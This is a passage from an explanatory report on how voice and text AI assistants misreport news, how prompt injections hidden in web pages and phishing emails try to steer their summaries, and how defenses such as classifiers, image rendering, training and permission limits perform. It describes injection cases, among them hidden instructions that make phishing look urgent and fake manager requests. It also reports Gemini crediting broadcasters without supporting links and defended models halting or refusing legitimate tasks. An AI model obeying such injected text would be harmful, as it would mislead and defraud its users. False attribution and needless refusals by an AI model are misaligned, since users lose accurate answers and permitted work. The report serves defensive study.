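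### How often assistants misreport the news

Journalists covered these cases because they were striking, so the cases don't show how often assistants are wrong. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, gives a better idea. For the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches by the public, and the researchers didn't choose them to trip the assistants up. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

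They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support, missing links and false statements about where information came from. The table gives the results for each assistant. Its last column uses the study's counts for general accuracy and leaves out misquotations. The overall figure is 20% when misquotations are included.

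| Assistant | Answers rated | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| All four | 2,709 | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the serious sourcing problems. Without it, the share of responses with such problems falls from 31% to 18%. But Gemini also had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. An assistant can evidently state facts correctly but misattribute them, so a company that tests only whether its summaries are true could miss serious attribution errors.

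Many of Gemini's failures would be easy to miss by ear. In 54% of its answers, it credited a broadcaster in words, such as "according to CBC News", without a link that supported the credit. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. In one answer to the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Gemini said that "CBC News emphasizes" a point about the Los Angeles fires, but none of its five links led to CBC. A listener would hear the broadcaster's name but not the links, which a reader could check.

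The researchers may have encouraged this behavior. They began every question by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have claimed to follow the request without doing so. Few people phrase questions that way. The journalists were also judging how assistants treated their own employers' work, and some of those employers are in dispute with AI companies. CBC/Radio-Canada, for instance, is suing OpenAI.

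The study did not test voice. The broadcasters saved each answer's text and links, and the journalists rated those. The 31% figure would also be hard to apply to speech, because a missing link counted as a failure and a purely spoken answer has no links.

The results are also more than a year old. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o. By then, the share of BBC-rated answers with significant problems had already fallen to 37%, from 51% in a BBC study published that February.

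The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. That August, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ran a different test, asking chatbots and search engines questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test was small, with 30 questions for six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The weak result for search summaries matters for voice assistants because these summaries, like the snippet that Google Home read out, give one ready-made answer drawn from the web.

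### Injected instructions on web pages

None of those errors required anyone to write text aimed at AI systems, but some people now do. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang counted instructions to AI systems on the public web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published in April 2026. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for nearly 4,000 known phrases, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject.

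They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches on two other services brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites). The table shows what the instructions seemed to be for. Some had more than one purpose, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
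| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the system's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain confidential information | 13 | 10 |

Website owners had placed 78% of the instructions on their own sites, mainly to interfere with companies' automated collection of their pages. Instructions meant to promote something are the most likely to change a spoken answer without making it sound odd, since they could lead an assistant to recommend a product or treat one site as the authority on a subject.

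The figure for promotion makes the practice look more common than it is, because a single host was responsible for 541 of the 542 instructions to cite a particular source. Across the collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, and about 87% of all instructions were invisible to someone viewing the page.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked by having 13 models summarize pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for pages reduced to plain text, and 8% for small models given plain text. The commercial models followed the instruction in only five of 800 trials. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as an attack but still followed it.

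These rates are weak evidence about a skilled attack on a voice assistant. The instructions were mostly crude, and many were requests for nonsense, which a listener would notice at once. The tests also used a model without a product's safeguards, so a commercial assistant might do better.

The count is a minimum because, as Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge, a search for known English phrases misses instructions in other languages or unfamiliar wording. They found that 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's task outright, but many of their search phrases targeted that kind of instruction, so the method favored this result. The count would also exclude a page that only makes a false claim, although an assistant could read that claim aloud.

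The problem may have grown since then. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google did not estimate how common they were on the web as a whole, so the increase could be from a very small number.

### Phishing emails for people and assistants

Email is closer to the messages that voice assistants summarize, but the published counts are much more limited. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Barracuda reported on October 7. Each email targeted the reader with a password-protected attachment that led to malicious software or the theft of login details. It also contained hidden instructions for AI assistants, which could make their summaries present the email as legitimate or urgent.

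Barracuda did not say how many of these emails it had found, whether any assistant had followed the instructions or whether anyone had lost money. The attack would be awkward to carry out entirely by voice because the victim had to open an attachment, though a driver who heard that the email was urgent might open the attachment after parking.

In another of Barracuda's examples, which requires less from the victim, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details. Someone who heard it in the car could pass it on to a colleague without seeing the email. The aim is plausible, since earlier laboratory tests had made a summarizer misstate an invoice, but Barracuda's account doesn't show that the attack worked on anyone.

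Attackers also write hidden text for software that never talks to the user. In 2026, Luke Wescott of Sublime Security told IT Brew that in one week he had found a few dozen distinct phishing emails padded with harmless text, such as a romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that an AI filter would judge the email by the padding and let it through. "We did not see it work," Wescott said. These emails have a different purpose from Barracuda's cases and are not evidence of attempts to change a summary, so the two should not be counted together.

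### What a lack of reports can show

None of these records includes a confirmed case of an attacker changing a spoken answer and harming the person who heard it. How reassuring that is depends on how likely such a case would be to come to light. Suppose there have been *N* harmful cases, and each has an independent chance *r* of leading to a public report. The probability of seeing no reports is

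P(no reports) = (1 − r)ᴺ

If there had been 1,000 cases and one in 100 led to a report, the chance of no reports would be about 0.004%, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that there were fewer cases. If only one in 10,000 led to a report, the chance would be about 90%, and a lack of reports would be almost no evidence. The case count and both reporting rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real rate, *r*.

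The number of recorded cases is probably too low. For a case to be recorded, a victim has to realize that the answer was false, connect it with the assistant rather than the supposed sender, and tell someone who publishes it, and by then the audio is gone. People in the household trial of Alexa blamed wrong answers on a bug, and official fraud statistics have no category for voice assistants.

The cases that became public were unusually easy to notice and prove. The BBC reporter expected a strange answer and recorded it on video. Apple's false headlines stayed on the screen, where people could photograph them, and they concerned public events that anyone could check. Livdahl heard Alexa's answer herself and knew it was dangerous. She posted a screenshot of the device's activity log as proof, according to Republic World's *Amazon fixes issue after Alexa 'challenges' 10-year-old*. A false message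 about a changed meeting is harder to notice and prove because it sounds ordinary and only one person hears it.

People are probably more likely to report large losses. Someone who has sent $5,000 to a thief will usually try to find out what happened, and may still have the original message on their phone. The manager who supposedly asked for the money can deny it. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence that large thefts are rare than that small deceptions are rare.

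The fact that people would rarely report harm is not evidence that it is occurring. There would also be no reports if no attacker had ever succeeded. Attackers might not have tried, since phone calls and plain phishing emails already make money and don't depend on the victim asking an assistant for a summary. Claims that hidden attacks are common need direct evidence, such as altered summaries that match an injected message.

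Assistant makers are in the best position to look for altered answers, since they can compare what an assistant said with the text it was given. With users' consent, reviewers could check a random sample of spoken summaries against the original messages. If they found no altered answers in 30,000 summaries, they could be 95% confident that the rate among the users sampled was below about one in 10,000, which would still allow up to about 100 altered answers per million.

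## Tests of protective measures

Developers can also try to stop a false answer before anyone hears it. They can screen the incoming text, train the model to ignore instructions in it, limit what the assistant may do after reading it, or change how the answer is spoken. Most published tests of these measures use text-based assistants, and they measure the assistant's actions more often than its answers.

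A false message from a manager is a useful test case because an assistant can resist an injected version of it and still repeat a plain one. In SafeBreach's demonstration, Gemini announced that the user's manager wanted research documents in a shared folder. A stranger with an unsaved number could try to get the same result in two ways. In the injected version, the stranger's notification contains an instruction to report a message from the manager. In the plain version, the notification contains no instruction, and the stranger claims to be the manager writing from a new phone.

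Testers usually report two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, and utility is the share of the user's tasks that the assistant completes. Both are necessary because an assistant could resist every attack by doing nothing. Many of the figures below come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injected instructions in simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks.

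### Screening incoming text

*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes content scanning, in which a scanner searches text for signs of an injection, such as a request for passwords, and then removes or blocks the text. The scanner can use fixed patterns or a trained classifier.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested a published classifier, PromptGuard 2, with Gemma, an open model from Google. On AgentDojo, the classifier reduced attack success from 39.5% to 16.1%. But utility during attacks fell from 64.0% to 42.9%, probably because the classifier blocked text that also held information the user needed. Utility without attacks did not change.

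According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may leave out suspicious content or decline to answer when one of several emails is malicious. Another Google help page lists the notices Gemini displays, such as "Some content was excluded for security reasons". Unless the assistant also speaks the notice, a listener will assume the summary is complete.

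Most of a classifier's alarms could be false even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that one message in 10,000 is an attack, and the classifier catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Out of a million messages, it would flag 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless messages, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. A company may hesitate to make a classifier stricter for this reason.

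Paraphrasing untrusted text before the assistant summarizes it can also make injections less likely to succeed. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that paraphrasing reduced the success rate of disguised injections from 14.4% to 4.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 22.2% to 10.0% on a small Llama model, and from 21.1% to 3.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Marking the untrusted text lowered the success rate on Haiku but not on Llama. A developer who paraphrases messages would have to keep the originals so that users could still hear them verbatim.

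A classifier may catch the injected version of the manager's message, but it has much less to detect in the plain version. The two detectors that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested on false claims of authority did about as well as guessing. Paraphrasing the message would preserve the false claim.

### Passing on less text, or changing its form

An assistant often needs only a small part of what it fetches. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) tests a method in which a model first states what information it expects, in what format and within what limits, and then extracts only that information. If a user asks what day a delivery will arrive, the model extracts only a date, so an instruction elsewhere in the message never reaches the next step. Combined with a backup check, the method kept average attack success below 1% on three models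 in AgentDojo.

Summaries are harder because the assistant needs the whole message. For this case, the backup check shows the text to a model and tests whether the model tries to use a tool. If it doesn't, the check treats the text as safe, so a message that only makes the assistant say something false would pass.

Another option is to give the assistant only the text a person would see. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest comparing an app's accessibility data with its visible screen to find hidden text. This would probably have removed the hidden text in Gibney's invoice email. It would not remove visible instructions, which someone who hears only a summary doesn't see either. In Deivasigamani and colleagues' tests of phone agents, visible instructions worked about as well as hidden ones.

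In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) kept all the text but converted it to an image. Developers train models to follow instructions mainly with text examples, so models are less likely to follow the same instructions in an image, even though they can read them. With a fixed set of document attacks, the success rate against GPT-5.4 mini fell from 75% to zero.

The researchers then let attackers adapt. They combined two automated methods with 144 hours of work by seven human experts, and counted a case as a failure if any attack succeeded. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 9.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% on GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 97.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

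Giving the model text as pictures at most doubled the cost of running it. It also caused reading errors, which can lead to confident wrong answers and matter most for exact strings such as account numbers. The protection may not last. When the researchers trained three models on harmless instructions in images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often.

Zhang and colleagues also tried converting untrusted text to speech before giving it to the model. This lowered the attack success rate from 27.3% to 1.3% with GPT-Audio Mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% with Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. They call this a proof of concept and don't recommend deploying it. Another reason for caution is that speech made some models more likely to accept a false premise in the experiments with the imaginary car horn, so a model that ignores spoken instructions could still believe false claims it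 hears.

### Training the model

Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in outside text. One method, SecAlign++, uses pairs of responses to text that contains an injection and trains the model to prefer the response that follows the user. A model trained this way may learn to distrust everything in the text. Dhouib and colleagues describe a task in which a model had to change a password without further help. The undefended model retrieved the verification code through its tools and changed the password, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code.

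Their own method, RAISED, uses the original model's behavior as the target. The original model completes a task with clean text, and the researchers record its probabilities for each next token. They then train a copy to produce the same probabilities whether or not the text contains an injection, by minimizing

L(θ) = E Σᵢ D(qᵢ ‖ p_θ(· | h′ᵢ))

Here *qᵢ* is the original model's set of probabilities at step *i*, *p_θ* is the copy's, and *h′ᵢ* is the preceding text, with or without the injection. *D* measures how much the two sets differ and is zero when they match. The training is meant to eliminate the injected passage's influence on the response, as measured by Δ earlier.

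Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, changed how much attention a model pays to untrusted text. A language model has many attention heads, components that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The researchers gave each head an adjustable gate for each source of text:

weight on token *j* ∝ σ(g) × exp(sⱼ)

The score *sⱼ* is the head's usual measure of relevance. The gate σ(*g*) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the token is trusted, and a value near 0 nearly shuts the token out. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the method trains only 46,080 parameters.

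The table gives AgentDojo results from both papers. The Gemma and Llama rows come from different test setups, so only comparisons within each model are fair.

| Model and defense | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no defense | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| Gemma, user's request repeated after the text | 83.5% | 64.4% | 34.1% |
| Gemma, SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
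| Gemma, RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defense | 53.7% | 36.2% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SecAlign++ | 67.0% | 63.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Heads of Security | 58.5% | 52.4% | 0.9% |

Training did far better here than repeating the request. The loss of utility is clearer on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside text can contain instructions the assistant should follow. SecAlign++ reduced Gemma's utility there from 61.7% to 45.6%, and Heads of Security reduced Llama's from 33.7% to 18.3%. RAISED reduced Gemma's by less than two points, but Dhouib and colleagues tested it only against attacks written without knowledge of the defense.

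Ignoring an attack only partly helps a listener if the model doesn't mention it. Shilov and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to summarize emails and flag injected instructions. It flagged 11.0% of them without the defense and 3.1% with it. When they kept only the gates that increased attention to untrusted text, the detection rate rose to 28.2%, and the model still sent the attacker's email in fewer than 1% of cases. Developers may therefore be able to train for resistance and detection together, though all three detection rates are low.

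Training of this kind should help against the injected version of the manager's message, but the plain version contains no instruction to ignore. Warning the model about false statements may not help much. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) found that warnings in the user's request were ineffective, while warnings in the developer's instructions helped a little but failed against well-disguised statements.

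### Limiting what the assistant may do

Permission limits are meant to contain attacks that get past the model. The software labels text by its source and blocks untrusted text from triggering sensitive actions, such as sending an email. *CausalArmor* (2026), for example, separates privileged tools, which send or write, from tools that only search or read, and focuses on protecting the privileged ones.

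In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that withholds tools from the model. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, across three models, the filter reduced attack success to zero, but utility fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

Wang and colleagues tested eight defenses of various kinds and found none that combined strong security, high utility and low delay. Some defenses that control actions tripled the amount of computation, and others refused complex tasks too early. Delay is likely to be a bigger problem in speech than in text, because a user who hears nothing for several seconds may think the assistant has failed.

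*LivePI* (2026) points out that controls on tools take effect only after the model has read the text. In the manager example, such controls could stop the assistant from sharing the documents on its own, but it could still announce the request, and the user could then share them from a laptop.

### Google's layers

Google combines several of these measures. Its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five defenses that supplement the training of its Gemini models: classifiers that screen emails and files, reminders to the model to stay on the user's task, removal of suspicious links, confirmation of risky actions, and notices that tell users when an attack has been blocked. Google illustrates the notices with a yellow banner and a "Learn more" link, which are of little use to a driver.

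The notification flaw that Yair reported two months later exposed a weakness in spoken confirmation. According to TechRepublic, Gemini's security checks detected a legitimate request for permission while the user heard something harmless, so the user's "yes" counted as consent. Google's classifier fix, which SecurityWeek dates to mid-November 2025, makes a similar attack less likely to reach the model, but it doesn't by itself ensure that users hear what they are agreeing to.

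*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google now updates its defenses. Human and automated testers look for new attacks, and software generates variations of them for retraining the classifiers. A central policy engine lets Google change rules about links, confirmations and combinations of tools without waiting for retraining. Google runs simulated attacks with each defense on and off, which is the right comparison, but Gavish reports that attack success rates fell without giving figures.

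Google keeps updating its defenses because attackers can adapt to them. In older tests, attacks that adapted to Gemini 2.0's defenses did better than fixed ones in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek.

### Measures for the spoken answer

The remaining measures change what the listener hears. Experiments in related settings support some of them, but none of the studies of listeners, screen reader users or phone calls tested them on an assistant's altered summaries.

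Ordinary software could use the app's record of where a message came from to announce the sender, leaving the model to summarize only the content. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) notes that an application already has a record of whether text came from the developer, the user or an outside document, so it doesn't have to judge the content. A messaging app also has the sender's number or account. The software should check that number or account against the user's contacts, because a stranger can often choose the name that appears on an account.

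This works best if the assistant summarizes each message separately, because the software may be unable to trace a sentence in a combined summary to its sender. Separate summaries would also prevent a stranger's message from changing the summary of a friend's message, but they would take longer to hear and give no overview of the messages together.

**Verbatim reading.** The assistant could read the source word for word on request, or automatically when a message mentions money, passwords or health. The closest evidence is the question-answering experiment in which a short sentence from the source helped listeners reject wrong answers. The software should send the stored text straight to the speech synthesizer, because a model asked to repeat the text could change it. Choosing sensitive messages automatically would require another classifier, which would miss some and wrongly flag others.

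A second voice or a sound could mark quoted words, as quotation marks do on a page. The software would have to use this marker only for words that match the stored message. If the model decided what counted as a quotation, an invented message from a manager would get the marker too and might sound more authentic. People seem to notice sounds in email, since a redesigned warning with a bell reached most of its screen reader users, but this doesn't show that they would remember what a second voice means.

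The assistant could store exactly what it played, including the point at which the user interrupted. A "yes" would then count as consent only to a question the user had heard. This would directly address the weakness in Gemini's voice confirmation. With a text-first system, the developer can store the script and the playback position. With a model that produces speech directly, the developer may have to keep the audio, which takes more storage and creates a privacy risk.

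**Confirmation on a screen.** Before a risky action, the phone could show the real sender, the original words and the proposed action. Google already asks users to confirm some actions, such as deleting calendar events, but has published no success rates for this measure. Because confirmation covers only the assistant's actions, it can't protect someone who hears a false request and carries it out themselves.

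The table applies each measure to the manager example. "Tested" means researchers measured how well the measure worked against injected instructions, usually by counting actions. The last two columns are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | Evidence | Injected version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Tested | Blocked if the classifier recognizes it | Probably passes |
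| Only visible text | Proposed | Blocked only if the instruction is hidden | Passes |
| Text as a picture or audio | Tested | Less likely to work | Passes |
| Model training | Tested | Less likely to work, but the model may not mention it | Passes |
| Permission limits | Tested | The assistant can't share the files, but may announce the request | Same |
| Sender from the record | Related setting | The listener hears that the number is unsaved | Same |
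| Verbatim reading | Related setting | The listener hears the stranger's words, which may sound odd | The listener hears the lie in full |
| Separate voice | Related setting | The invented message doesn't get the second voice | The second voice reads the lie as a quotation |
| Matching record | Proposed | Doesn't prevent the answer, but helps explain it later | Same |
| Screen confirmation | Related setting | Shows the real sender if the assistant is about to act | Same |

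Announcing the sender from the record is the only measure that gives the listener a useful clue in both versions before any action begins. The evidence for this measure is indirect. In experiments by Gaiser and Utz, naming a weak source made spoken answers less credible. The measure would fail if the attacker had taken over the manager's real account, because the record would then show the manager's name.

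### Costs for listeners

Good attribution takes time. In the Larkfield example, mentioning the unsaved number and the firm's signature lengthens the answer from six words to 18. At 150 words a minute, that adds about five seconds, or 48 seconds over ten messages. People may tire of this and interrupt, turn it off or stop listening to the part that matters.

An assistant could save time by using the full form only for strangers. For a saved contact, "Dana says" is enough if the software has matched the number. This also makes the full form stand out more. A warning in every message would probably lose its effect, and even people who understand a warning don't always heed it, as one participant in the scam-call experiment showed.

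Screen confirmation excludes people who most need to work by voice. A driver can't safely read the sender's details, and a blind person can't use a confirmation page that a screen reader can't read. If the assistant accepts a spoken "yes" from these users instead, they lose the protection.

For a driver, the assistant could hold the request until the car is parked. Sharing research documents can usually wait, and the delay gives the driver a chance to call the manager. For a blind user, the page could put the sender and original text first and let a screen reader spell them out. Neither solution suits every case, since a driver may need to send an urgent message and a blind user may be wearing headphones with the phone out of reach.

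### Why good scores may not carry over

A defense can do well on one kind of input and poorly on another, even when the attack is identical. Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models by putting the same injected text either in the results that a tool returned or in the description of what the tool does. Moving the text reversed the security ranking of 44.9% of model pairs. Attack success rose from 8.8% to 74.6% against Gemini 3 Flash but fell from 54.9% to 6.8% against GPT-4.1.

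How well defenses worked also depended on where the injection was. Repeating the user's request reduced attack success from 18.1% to 10.4% when the injection was in a tool's results, but success rose slightly, from 51.1% to 54.6%, when it was in the tool's description. Someone who sends a text message can't normally edit a tool's description, so these figures don't predict the risk from messages, but they do show that a company can't assume a score from emails will hold for notifications, calendar entries or web pages. The difference between locations also varied by model. For the median model, testing only the tool's results understated the higher of the two success rates by just 1.4 points.

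A defense can also make a model worse at handling later requests in a conversation. Shilov and colleagues gave Llama models three unrelated tasks in a row. When the second task came with untrusted text, the SecAlign++ version completed it only 43% of the time, while the undefended model almost always succeeded. In one conversation, the defended model was still giving a pad thai recipe after the user had asked about a mouse and a cookie. The researchers suspect the cause was training on single exchanges, which would be a poor match for a voice assistant that keeps listening for a reply.

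Attackers can also change their methods after a defense appears. None of the fixed attacks in one benchmark worked on GPT-OSS-20B, with or without a defense, so a developer could not have used those results to choose between defenses. Shilov and colleagues then used attacks from models trained to write better injections. The highest success rates were 97% with no defense, 85% with SecAlign++ and 10% with Heads of Security.

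Even a test that involves summaries may not measure whether the summaries are true. In another of their tests, the user asked Llama to summarize some emails, and an attack succeeded if the model sent an email for the attacker. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time with no defense, 12.7% with SecAlign++ and never with Heads of Security. If the model had falsely told the user that their manager wanted the research documents, but had not sent an email, the test would have counted the attack as a failure.
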